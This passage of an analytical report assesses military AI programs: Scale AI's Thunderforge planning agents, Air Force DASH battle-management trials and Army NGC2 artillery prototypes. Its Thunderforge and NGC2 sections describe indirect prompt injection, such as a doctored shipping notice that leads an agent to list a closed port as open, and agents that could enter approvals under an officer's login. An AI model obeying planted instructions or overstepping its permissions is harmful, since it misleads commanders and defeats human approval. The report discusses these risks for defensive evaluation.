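| Initiation | 10 | 10 |
| Mission analysis | 40 | 25.6 |
| Course-of-action development | 50 | 50 |
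| Analysis and wargaming | 50 | 50 |
| Comparison | 15 | 15 |
| Approval | 15 | 15 |
| Plan or order development | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 225.6 |

The staff saves 14.4 hours, or 6 percent of the total. The overall saving is 36 percent of mission analysis's share of the work, so it would be 3.6 percent if mission analysis took a tenth of the time and 10.8 percent if it took three tenths. With the table's figures, eliminating mission analysis would save less than 17 percent. A finding about mission analysis therefore can't support the sponsored page's claim about planning as a whole.

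The saving could shrink further if the commander's next briefing is fixed for the following morning, since the staff would finish early. It could also grow if better mission analysis saved rework later, or if the staff spent the spare hours wargaming another option. The published figure doesn't distinguish these cases.

Simulation offers more room for improvement. The same Newsroom America summary repeats a claim that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that traditionally takes specialists weeks of coding. If a staff waits three weeks for a scenario within a twelve-week plan, cutting the wait to one day would save 20 days out of 84, or 24 percent. In a crisis, staffs tend to skip the modeling, so the agent would save no time but might improve the plan. Someone would still have to check that the scenario matches the plan, and that may take longer when a machine wrote the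 code.

### Scale AI's case for "agentic warfare"

Scale AI argued in its January 2026 paper that military staffs still work much as they have since Napoleon codified the staff system in 1803. By its account, a theater-level plan can take up to two years and ends as a static document in a binder, and even small adjustments can take months. Meanwhile, technology changes, as it did with cheap drones in Ukraine, and much of a plan can become irrelevant once an enemy makes the first move.

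Scale AI's remedy is a "planning multiverse", in which agents would run thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations of a scenario and planners would choose among the courses of action that did best. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, the blog post that introduced the company's paper, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that agents "will be designed to run" simulations overnight, so this was still planned. Scale AI also hoped for "living plans" that agents would keep updating from live intelligence, but conceded in the paper that this was "not yet a capability".

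The paper also describes a companion to Thunderforge that Scale AI calls agentic alerting. When an agent notices something odd in one sensor's data, it directs a second sensor to look, then warns the staff if the two sensors agree. Scale AI expected the two systems to work together, so that an alert could start the drafting of countermeasures. That would bring planning agents closer to the kill chain than the tasks the DIU originally listed.

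#### Who moves "on the loop"

The passages on human control are the most contentious, partly because the meanings of the terms shift. Scale AI describes being in the loop as approving every action, and being on the loop as having higher-level courses of action "presented for decision". By the usual definitions, a commander who must choose a course of action before anything happens is still in the loop for that step.

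Tadross and Jonker wrote in a blog post that commanders must stop "manually reviewing every data packet". Commanders in joint planning already don't do that, because their staffs read the data and brief them. The role that would change is that of the staff officers, who would supervise agents doing the intermediate work instead of doing it themselves. Tadross's remark to IEEE Spectrum about operators fits this reading better than the blog post does.

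That change is easier to defend than handing decisions to a machine, and it may free staff for better work. But officers who receive a finished comparison lose an unintended check on the data, because spending two days collecting fuel figures teaches an officer which ones are doubtful.

Scale AI argues for urgency by pointing to hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, which can outpace human reactions, and the paper cites Phalanx as a precedent. This is a good argument for missile defense, but it lends little support to taking people out of a process that lasts weeks or months, where an hour of checking adds almost no delay. The company partly recognized the difference and proposed delegating authority by type of mission, with wide autonomy for reversible or tightly bounded actions and direct human decisions for individual targeting, fighting in cities and anything that could escalate a war.

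#### The weaknesses Scale AI concedes

In its recommendations, Scale AI described agentic systems as mature technology "ready for immediate use". Elsewhere in the paper, it gave a more cautious and better-supported account, calling agentic planning a nascent capability and acknowledging that standard ways of measuring AI reliability were immature.

An enemy might attack the system through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document that an agent will later read and may treat as orders. A doctored shipping notice might contain an instruction to list a closed port as open. Scale AI warned that a manipulated agent could produce plausible but wrong courses of action that people approve under time pressure. This warning is in tension with the paper it appears in, which argues throughout for more speed. The company added that a model's written reasoning does not prove that its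 conclusions are sound, because a convincing explanation can hide an error or manipulation.

The paper's best example of good practice is a modest one from 2020, when the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested software that watched camera feeds for intruders around military sites. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness, but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The center advised halving the guard force in the conditions where the software did well, and using the maximum number of guards, or even switching the software off, at dawn and dusk. The paper includes no similar guide for planners on which kinds of plan, region and data Thunderforge's agents handle badly.

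Scale AI recommended that the department run a future experiment comparing planning staffs with and without agents. The 2026 advertising suggests that a research organization later ran control groups. If so, that work probably came after the recommendation, because Scale AI would have had good reason to include a favorable result in a paper about the advantages of agents.

### Tests of language models in planning and wargames

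Published work from 2025 and 2026 supports a limited role for language models more firmly than it supports the "multiverse", and the best-supported use is routine staff work. In an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, members of an Army unit described using AI in planning during a rotation (a scheduled period of training or deployment) and found it most valuable in five planning functions. They assigned AI to the work of the staff, which under Army doctrine runs estimates, compares options and turns guidance into written orders, while commanders frame the problem and accept risk. The unit was reporting on its own experience, without a comparison group, but it had no product to sell.

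In November 2025 the Army's Command and General Staff College ran a wargame with AI for novice planners. A favorable analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) credits AI with letting the students get through more work and apply doctrine more deeply. The college's faculty had led the Army's effort to bring AI into military education, so some of the enthusiasm was to be expected. The result may also transfer poorly to Pacific Command, because novices often gain most from a tool that supplies the standard answer, while an experienced staff already knows that answer and needs help with what is unusual about the case.

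#### Wargames without an answer key

Evidence is thinner where the model plays an opponent or judges the outcome. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on November 28, 2025. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the aim was to find out whether teams of people and AI were viable in military wargaming and what conditions they would need. The organizers put AI into every part of the game at once, which gives a broad view of the problems but makes it hard to tell which uses helped. Scale AI published its claim about mature technology roughly six weeks later.

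*Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published on the CIA's website, describes a small test in which US intelligence staff paired six human players with AI agents, each given a set temperament. The staff reported preliminary signs that conversational AI could complement intelligence officers' skills. A test with six players can show that the method runs and produces interesting conversations, but not that it leads to better decisions.

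Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 recent works on AI in wargames and placed the games on a spectrum by how open-ended they are. Chess, with its fixed rules and clear winner, lies near one end. At the other, players describe their moves in ordinary language and a referee proposes what happens next. Thunderforge spans much of this range. A physics-based simulator can calculate whether a missile reaches a ship, but whether an ally will open its airfields to American fighters is an open-ended question. If a language model supplies the answer, the simulator will use that guess as an input.

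This limits what "validated" can mean in Scale AI's paper. War on the Rocks noted that wargames exist largely because there is so little real-world data on the situations they explore. Nobody can compare a simulated war over Taiwan with a real one. A course of action that wins 90 percent of simulated runs does so under the simulator's assumptions, and its chance of success in a real war might be much higher or lower.

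Scale AI's paper cites joint work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as an example of how a model's bias toward escalation can affect its output in military decision-making. If the same model plays both sides in an overnight run, its bias affects every game. Mixing models from different sources, as Scale AI prefers, would help somewhat if the models don't share the bias.

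#### Drafting options, and trusting them

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, comes closer to what Thunderforge is meant to do. It drafts courses of action from a description of the mission, and its developers tried it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A game with complete rules is a fair place to compare speed, but a weak test of whether a course of action would survive bad information, exhausted troops or an enemy who behaves unexpectedly. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, credits AI with advantages including speed, more options and less mental load on commanders and staffs, but warns against relying too heavily on its output.

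When many analyses agree, they can also make people too confident. In a March 2026 article on AI and military judgment, Defense One (2026) quoted a warning that confirmatory evidence can increase people's confidence while bringing them "no closer to the truth". A thousand simulated runs with the same wrong fuel figure would have that effect on the planner on the invented island. The same month, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a podcast that he worried about users depending too much on a single tool whose developer might tamper with it.

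Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests, and none of the tests examined Thunderforge itself. The tests also do not settle whether agents connected to simulators help an experienced joint staff find more of a plan's flaws. Researchers could largely answer that question by hiding, say, twenty known flaws in each of several plans, giving the plans to staffs with and without agents, and counting the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent. They could also include a few wrong database entries to see whether anyone noticed. Secrecy around military AI makes such evidence hard for outsiders to get. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has argued that many claims for military AI remain untested and that Congress and the public lack basic facts about the programs.

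### Where the project stood in late 2026

In January 2026 Scale AI described Thunderforge as a prototype whose testing was "underway" at both commands. By October, Newsroom America's summary described agentic AI as in use across Pacific and European Command through the project. Scale AI's undated page *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector* still lists Thunderforge among the DIU's initiatives. The page uses "Super Intelligence" where companies used to write "AI", so it was probably revised after Trump's order of September 29, 2026.

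All of these descriptions come from the vendor or resemble its material. Thunderforge was probably still a prototype on trial with two headquarters, past the demonstration stage and already used in at least one exercise. Public sources don't establish that a commander had used it to plan a real operation, or that the DIU had extended it to other commands as it hoped to.

Slow progress toward a permanent program wouldn't by itself show that the prototype had failed. Scale AI complained that a pilot typically takes two years or more to become a program of record, which has its own continuing place in the budget, and that only one major new AI program had done so in nearly a decade. Two years from the award would be March 2027.

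By then, Thunderforge may be running alongside other Pentagon projects or competing with them. The Pentagon's 2026 priorities include Ender's Foundry, a project for AI-enabled simulation, and Agent Network, which has the same two commands as partners. The CDAO describes Agent Network as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

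## The Air Force's DASH experiments in battle management

No published test report supports Scale AI's figure of 36 percent for Thunderforge. The Air Force has released more about its own trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software proposes options to battle managers. A battle manager follows the fight on a screen, in a ground station or a radar aircraft, and directs aircraft to their tasks. Battle managers make these decisions in minutes, while Thunderforge's planners have weeks. In DASH, a course of action might be a single strike on a missile launcher, with the aircraft, weapon, tanker and jamming it needs.

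### How the trials worked

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which experiments with command technology at Nellis Air Force Base, has hosted the trials since April 2025. They last two weeks and use unclassified data so that companies and allies can easily take part. Each trial in 2025 tested one part of the Transformational Model, an Air Force framework that splits command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

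- April 2025, "perceive actionable entity": the software worked out which actions against an object were possible, permitted and desirable. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for US and Canadian battle managers.
- July 2025, "match effectors": the software ranked the weapons that could destroy a given target. Six companies and a military team took part, with Air Force battle managers.
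- September 2025, "generate battle courses of action": the software built a whole option, including supporting aircraft, routes and timing. Six companies and a military team worked with US, Canadian and British crews.

Crews first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools to set a baseline, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Programmers watched them, wrote software for the chosen decision and tested it in further runs, which lasted 45 minutes each in July. The Air Force then compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

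The April crews played a scenario unaided first and then a similar one with software, according to the official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). People usually do better the second time, with or without new tools, so the comparison doesn't separate the software's help from the effect of practice. The Air Force could have separated them by having half the crews start with the software, or by having one group play twice without it.

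The releases also don't explain how the judges evaluated solutions. In April, a valid solution had to respect constraints such as the rules of engagement and the time available. In September, the standard was "viability and tactical validity". The Air Force hasn't said who applied it, how many options the judges scored, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that DASH was experimentation, whereas people go into a test expecting to pass.

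### Time, quantity and usable options

In April, teams of people and software made decisions seven times faster on average than people alone, according to Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with those of people.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, recalled in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that in July crews took 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as equal to people's.

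The clearest figures come from September, when crews took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were usable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were usable.

| Trial | People alone | With software or software alone | Usable, people | Usable, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
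| April 2025 | no time given | team decides 7 times faster | no figure | errors "on par" with people |
| July 2025 | 3 options in 16 min (5 min 20 s each) | 10 options in 8 s (0.8 s each) | no figure | about 70% for one company's tool |
| September 2025 | about 19 min | under 1 min | 48% | 97% for the best tool |
| May 2026 | 50 to 60 min per task | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | no figure | no figure |

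The speed figures for July vary widely. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold speed advantage per option from Claude's numbers. Col. John Ohlund, who took over the team from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. One crew member put the unaided process at about 10 minutes, not 16 minutes. The figures may describe different tasks or different companies' tools.

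None of the July figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the options. If a battle manager spent one minute on each of the ten options, she would finish in 10 minutes and 8 seconds, only 1.6 times faster than 16 minutes. If she checked only the first three, she would finish about five times faster. The sevenfold gain in April is more informative because it covers the combined time of people and software, and a battle manager's report from May 2026 suggests a similar gain.

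More options are also less useful than the totals suggest. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent three minutes on each problem would have about 0.6 seconds per option. The software ranked its options by the commander's intent, so in practice the ranking determined which ones a person would see. The share of usable options near the top of the list would therefore matter more than the share among all 6,000, but the Air Force did not publish the share near the top.

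### A plausible option that fails

Claude told reporters that the machine-made options in the July results "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud.

An infrared sensor finds its target by heat, and thick cloud blocks much of that signal. An invented strike shows how an option with this flaw can look complete:

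1. A missile launcher appears on a road 90 kilometers from a patrolling fighter.
2. The software confirms that the fighter can reach it, has enough fuel and carries a bomb powerful enough to destroy the launcher.
3. It finds no civilians within the bomb's danger area and no conflict with the rules of engagement.
4. It ranks the option first because this fighter can strike soonest.
5. Cloud covers the road, so the bomb's sensor can't find the launcher.

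Every statement in the option is true, and the battle manager sees a list of passed checks. But the program never checked whether the sensor would work in the weather, and nothing on the screen shows that this check is missing, so she would have to notice it herself. An aircraft with a satellite-guided bomb might have been the better choice, even if it arrived four minutes later.

Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, said some of the results were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables, which a person would consider without being told. Claude also blamed the two-week limit on coding, which left no time for "checks and balances".

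One flaw of this kind can make many options unusable. In July, Ohlund estimated that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of usable options from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. By that estimate, the flaw caused more than two thirds of the unusable options. It is encouraging that one fix could correct so much, though the estimate did not come from a new run.

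Such a flaw can also make every option on a list fail at once. For example, if all ten options relied on infrared sensors, one bank of cloud would make them all unworkable.

### How much the 97 percent proves

The September result was much better than July's, and Ohlund reported no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). However, he added several qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

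The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and gave the crews an hour. Most crew members knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they normally use. The crews and the software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but Ohlund said the computer "does not forget," while the crews had to remember the material under pressure.

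The company with the best tool had cleaned up the briefing's spreadsheets and translated its written parts for its software. The 97 percent therefore reflects both the software and the programmers' preparation. In July, one industry team had told DefenseScoop that companies would build better tools if the Air Force released its data earlier. In a war, the data would change hourly, and somebody would have to keep preparing it.

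These conditions could also support the case for the software, because the first days of a real war would probably be unfamiliar and stressful too, and crews would face problems their training hadn't covered. Software that can absorb 20 new pages without forgetting any would be useful then. But the trial shows this advantage only where the pages are correct and contain what matters.

The September trial also barely tested the failure Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organizers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said weather hadn't been a primary focus and promised to add it to future models, so the improvement from July doesn't show that the software had learned to avoid infrared weapons in cloud.

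The Air Force reported the share of usable options for only the best tool, which favors the machines. Suppose 90 percent of the options from each of six tools were usable, and judges scored 30 options from each. The highest of the six scores would average about 96 percent because of luck. With 300 options from each, it would average about 92 percent. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the best tool's 97 percent and the crews' 48 percent, but the other tools' scores would show what a typical product could do. The gap is also less striking if the crews' score mostly reflects working outside their specialty.

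Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Under the Transformational Model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can execute.

### Linking the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, which joined the three functions from 2025 into one sequence. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the means of carrying out each one, and a third added the support needed (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data among tools from different companies. Members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time.

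Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, reported that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tools it completed five or six. The team also had a week of practice, so the software may not account for the whole gain. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the event, said the crews got more and better options in the second week as programmers acted on their comments.

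An early error in a linked sequence carries over into the later steps. If the second tool picks the infrared bomb, the third will arrange a tanker and a jamming aircraft around a strike that can't work, and the plan will look more complete than before. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that initial trends resembled the earlier successes. He didn't say what share of the options were usable.

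Another DASH took place in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario's fight, which is a good way to test whether software keeps using outdated instructions. The laboratory's software measured the crews' runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. But Henley did not publish the speeds or the shares of usable options in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The Air Force said it had designed the framework so that tools could later move to classified networks.

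### Language-model agents or other algorithms

The tools were of several kinds, and the Air Force hasn't disclosed which kind produced which result. Its releases mostly call them "microservices", small programs that each do one job, and it hasn't named the companies. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the April tools as "agentic AI" that acted with more initiative than a chatbot. One company, Raft, announced that the system it demonstrated at a DASH event combined AI agents with language models to process radar, chat and voice feeds, according to Defense and Munitions. Ohlund's warning that language models may not know military jargon also suggests that some of the tools used such models.

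Judging by the speed and the task, the fastest results look more like the work of conventional search or optimization software, which can score thousands of combinations of aircraft and weapons. Language models could have helped to read the incoming messages. The Air Force has not confirmed either point. Either way, producing a ranked list for each incoming task is a narrower job than choosing and running a series of steps toward a goal. In May 2026 software did pass results from one tool to the next, but the Air Force had set the order of the functions in advance.

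The 97 percent figure therefore isn't evidence for language-model agents in general, and even less so for Thunderforge, whose campaign plans are much harder to score than a weapon match. Other projects could copy the method of having the same people do the same kind of task with and without software and counting the usable results.

### What battle managers kept

In July 2025, when a task appeared on the battle manager's screen, the software produced a ranked list of options, often with its reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list. In September, 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on, so people were also correcting options. People still gave the orders, and Claude expected a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that options would work and to decide. Raft described its software as tasking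 friendly aircraft "under full human oversight" but did not specify whether each order waited for approval. All of this happened in simulations.

Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation, but can prepare the options for the general who can. He wanted computers to do that preparation and offer commanders a better "menu of decisions".

The crews didn't always know enough to correct the software's options. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the July 2025 trial, told DefenseScoop that he would normally think first of a reconnaissance aircraft, while a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued software that suggested options he wouldn't have considered, but said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He therefore might not be able to tell if the software proposed the wrong satellite.

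## The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototypes

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army program to put a whole division's data and applications on one shared system. Through it, the Army has connected software to howitzers, and two divisions, each a formation of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers, have fired live artillery with NGC2 prototypes since September 2025. The Air Force's DASH trials used comparable software in a simulation, where battle managers chose among options the computer generated.

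### What the Army is replacing

Army staffs have traditionally worked in separate sections for intelligence, logistics and artillery, each with its own computer system. The artillery's system, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), entered service in 1995, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). It automated much of the planning and firing, including pairing weapons with targets. But the sections' systems exchange data badly, so soldiers often read a number off one screen and type it into another.

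If an observer reports a target at grid 4821 5560, in units of ten meters, and a tired soldier types 4281 5560, the recorded position will be off by 5.4 kilometers.

NGC2 puts the separate systems on four shared layers:

- Transport: the radios, satellite links and private 5G networks that carry data.
- Infrastructure: the computers, from cloud servers to boxes in vehicles. In one exercise the division commander's armored vehicle carried computers that could keep applications running for other vehicles when outside links failed.
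- Data: a common pool of information from sensors, units and supply records.
- Applications: the programs that soldiers use. The one for artillery, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), will eventually replace AFATDS.

AI models work on the shared data and inside the applications, for example by labeling vehicles in drone video or forecasting ammunition use.

The Army hired two teams of companies. In July 2025 it gave Anduril a $99.6 million prototype contract to build all four layers for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. A team led by Lockheed Martin supplied only software for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii and ran it on the division's existing network equipment. According to a Lockheed Martin account carried by I-Connect007, Raft provided the data platform and voice commands, Accelint the display, and Rune the ammunition forecasts.

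### A call for fire by hand

A call for fire is a request for artillery, often from a forward observer, a soldier posted where he can see the target. Breaking Defense describes the chain a division uses when the target comes from intelligence reports:

1. The strike cell, a staff section that combines intelligence and artillery, receives the target and vets it, largely by hand.
2. The Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell manages the airspace, because a shell could hit a friendly helicopter or drone on its way. It also chooses the means of attack, which might be a gun, an aircraft or something that doesn't explode, such as jamming.
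3. If the choice is artillery, the fire control element picks the unit with the best position and the most rounds.
4. The fire direction center works out where to point the barrel and passes the result to the gun.
5. The crew aims and fires. Afterward soldiers judge the damage and report how much ammunition is left.

The target may drive off at any point in this chain. The guns are also in danger. US officers have concluded from the war in Ukraine that forces must move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire.

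### The same mission in Lightning Surge

The 25th Infantry Division tried its prototype in the Lightning Surge exercises. The first, in January 2026, introduced an early version. The second, in February, ran fire missions digitally from the observer to the gun. The table combines accounts from the Army, Lockheed Martin and Raft. The companies haven't published which kind of model performs each task, so the last column is partly inferred from the task.

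| Step | What the soldiers and software did | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Call for fire | An observer spotted a simulated target and sent its position from a digital device | Human decision |
| Reading the request | Raft's software took in the call, and the target appeared on a shared map at the command post | Other automation |
| Clearing the airspace | Soldiers gave voice commands, and the software combined video with live drone locations | Human decision with automation; a language model may have interpreted the speech |
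| Approval | Leaders at the command post checked the mission and approved it "with a few clicks" | Human decision |
| Cueing the guns | AXS took the target data from the data layer, and the fire direction center used it to calculate the firing data | Other automation, run by soldiers |
| Firing | The crew of an M777 howitzer fired | Human action |
| Tracking ammunition | The system recorded ammunition levels as weapons fired, and Rune's software used them for forecasts | Other automation |

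None of these steps is clearly the work of a language-model agent, and software can handle coordinates in a fixed format without a language model. Raft (2026) advertises "voice-enabled agentic perception", but neither Raft nor Lockheed Martin describes software that chose and ran its next step without a new instruction.

Raft also claims that its software compressed a "soldier intensive process into an automated workflow", but the decisions do not appear to have been automated. Raft's own list of functions has soldiers clearing the airspace and cueing the guns, and Estrada (2026) writes in *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army’s push* that leaders at the command post give the approval.

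The conditions were easy, and the division also used the event to demonstrate the system to senior visitors, one of whom fired a howitzer. The event therefore doesn't show how the system would handle ten calls for fire arriving at once over a jammed network. A third Lightning Surge in May 2026 was a harder test of the connections because it spread the system across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines.

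*Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026) quotes Sgt. Maj. Kenneth Alexander of the division's artillery as saying the new process was "taking out the element of human error". The process does remove typing errors, but if the observer misjudges the target's position, the wrong coordinates now reach the gun exactly as he sent them. Fewer soldiers handle the mission and might notice the mistake, so more depends on the leader who approves it.

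### Recognizing targets in the 4th Division's exercises

The 4th Infantry Division automated an earlier step. It developed its prototype in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, which began in September 2025 with one observer and one gun. In the second exercise, a drone watched the range and image-recognition software labeled an object as a tank, "which generates the fire mission", the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, told reporters in a press call transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). The software's label started a process that could end in a strike, without anyone typing up a request.

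The division had spent the previous week training the model on the old vehicles it uses as targets on that range, so recognizing them there is weak evidence that the model could identify a camouflaged tank or distinguish a friendly tank of the same shape. *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025), a company account, adds that people reviewed, validated and authorized actions before execution. The same models compared images from before and after the strike to judge whether the rounds had hit, so if they mistake a wreck for a live tank, they may also wrongly confirm that the strike destroyed it.

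The third exercise, in December 2025, went less smoothly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that AXS couldn't yet calculate every type of mission the division needed, and that one soldier called the live firing an "admin shoot", meaning it met a requirement without being realistic training. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. Ellis said the unfinished code hadn't been due until January.

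By the fifth exercise, software was also drafting options for commanders. According to a company account published by ASDNews (2026), a special operations unit passed a target to the Army, Anduril's Lattice proposed courses of action, a commander selected one, and the target went to a Marine Corps rocket launcher.

### Claims of speed without published measurements

Raft says targeting data moved "faster than human speed" in February 2026, but it gives no times and no comparison with crews working by hand. The claim is trivial in one sense, because computers always pass coordinates to each other faster than a person can type them. It can't apply to the whole mission, which waited for people to approve it.

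The Army's accounts of Lightning Surge contain no measured times either. Estrada writes that the digital process "greatly reduced time and errors", without figures for either. Several numbers exist for the 4th Division, but they measure different things, and most come from companies:

- Anduril said that crews using AXS were digitally ready in under 30 seconds, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. This is the time to get connected, and doesn't cover a fire mission.
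- An artillery battalion commander told reporters that getting three guns into position took "roughly about 10 minutes or less". Software doesn't do that part of the job.
- Striveworks (2026), which supplies AI models to the division, claimed 21 times faster target processing.
- Anduril claimed that NGC2 cut artillery timelines by 90 percent compared with the older systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal*.

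Anduril's 90 percent figure depends on which steps were timed. Suppose a mission done by hand takes ten minutes, with two spent judging the target and approving the strike and eight spent relaying, typing and fixing connections. Software that removed all eight minutes would save 80 percent. To reach 90 percent, people would also have to make their judgments in half the time. The figure could be right if that other work took up nine tenths of the old process, or if the measurement left out the human decisions. It could also mean that officers were approving strikes faster, which would be less welcome.

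The best-documented comparison comes from dry runs for the first Ivy Sting, where soldiers needed over two hours to troubleshoot AFATDS because of a problem with how it counts days, while the AXS crew was online before it had finished digging in the gun. A Breaking Defense reporter visited the exercise, so the account doesn't rest only on a company's claims, but a single incident doesn't establish how much time is typically saved. An earlier test, in 2025, compared units more directly. Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's NGC2 team, said in Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) that an armored battalion with NGC2 tools had a "decisive advantage" over its opponents, and that the two sides were roughly equal once the Army switched the tools off. He gave no figures.

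### The security memo of September 2025

On September 5, 2025, ten days before the 4th Division first fired a howitzer with AXS, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, warned in an internal memo that it was not secure and that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Breaking Defense obtained the memo first, and Reuters then saw it. The Reuters report, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), summarizes the memo's main findings.

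Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of user activity, so the Army couldn't tell who had looked at a classified file or changed something. The Army also couldn't verify that the software was secure. Applications from outside companies were running without Army security assessments. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

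The Army didn't dispute that the memo was genuine. Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and fix vulnerabilities. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the concerns had already been addressed. Palantir said no vulnerabilities were found in its own platform. That statement did not cover the access rules or the other companies' applications. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who ran the program office, told Defense News in the weeks after the first Ivy Sting that the Army had "rapidly burned down those risks to an acceptable level."

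These replies are plausible, because early prototypes often have such holes and the memo was meant to find them. But none of the officials or companies said publicly which controls they had added, or produced a test showing that a user could no longer open everything. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes a complaint that such concerns belonged in a discussion, not a memo. A discussion might have led to fixes just as quickly, but outsiders would probably never have learned about the flaws.

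By August 2026 the Army had also said that every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and that teams kept scanning software while it was in use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). A team playing the enemy attacked the 4th Division's network at Ivy Mass, the large exercise of May 2026. The Army's article on the exercise describes the attacks but doesn't report how well the network withstood them.

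### Permissions once agents act on the data

Chiulli's published findings concern human users, but the same gaps would do more damage with agents, which are already gaining access to the division's data. Air, formerly Govini, says its supply software for the 4th Division uses agentic AI to forecast ammunition and fuel needs and automate resupply, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air to Continue Supporting Army's NGC2 Initiative*.

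If a similar agent had an account like those of September 2025, it could expose more than a curious clerk who opens a few files he shouldn't. The agent would search whatever might help with its task, so it could pull a secret target list into an ammunition forecast and send the forecast to a truck driver. The leak would be unintentional, and without a log nobody would find out.

An enemy could also plant instructions in a supply message that the agent reads, a kind of attack Scale AI warned about in its paper on planning agents. An agent allowed only to read supply records and propose deliveries could at worst cause a truck to be sent to the wrong place, but one that can also write to the list of fire missions could change a target's coordinates.

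Human approval also depends on permissions. In a digital chain, an approval is a database entry, and the system must accept it only from an officer with the authority to make it. An agent running under the officer's login could enter an approval she never gave, and the log would show her name. Agents therefore need their own accounts, without permission to approve anything. Scanning code for flaws, as the Army now does, doesn't prevent this problem, because an agent with flawless code can still have too much access.

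Tight permissions conflict with the purpose of NGC2, which is to let every section see the others' data. The old systems were slow partly because they kept data separate, but that separation limited what one careless or hostile user could reach. An agent with too little access will also give bad answers, such as a forecast that omits a battery whose records it can't open.

### The program in late 2026

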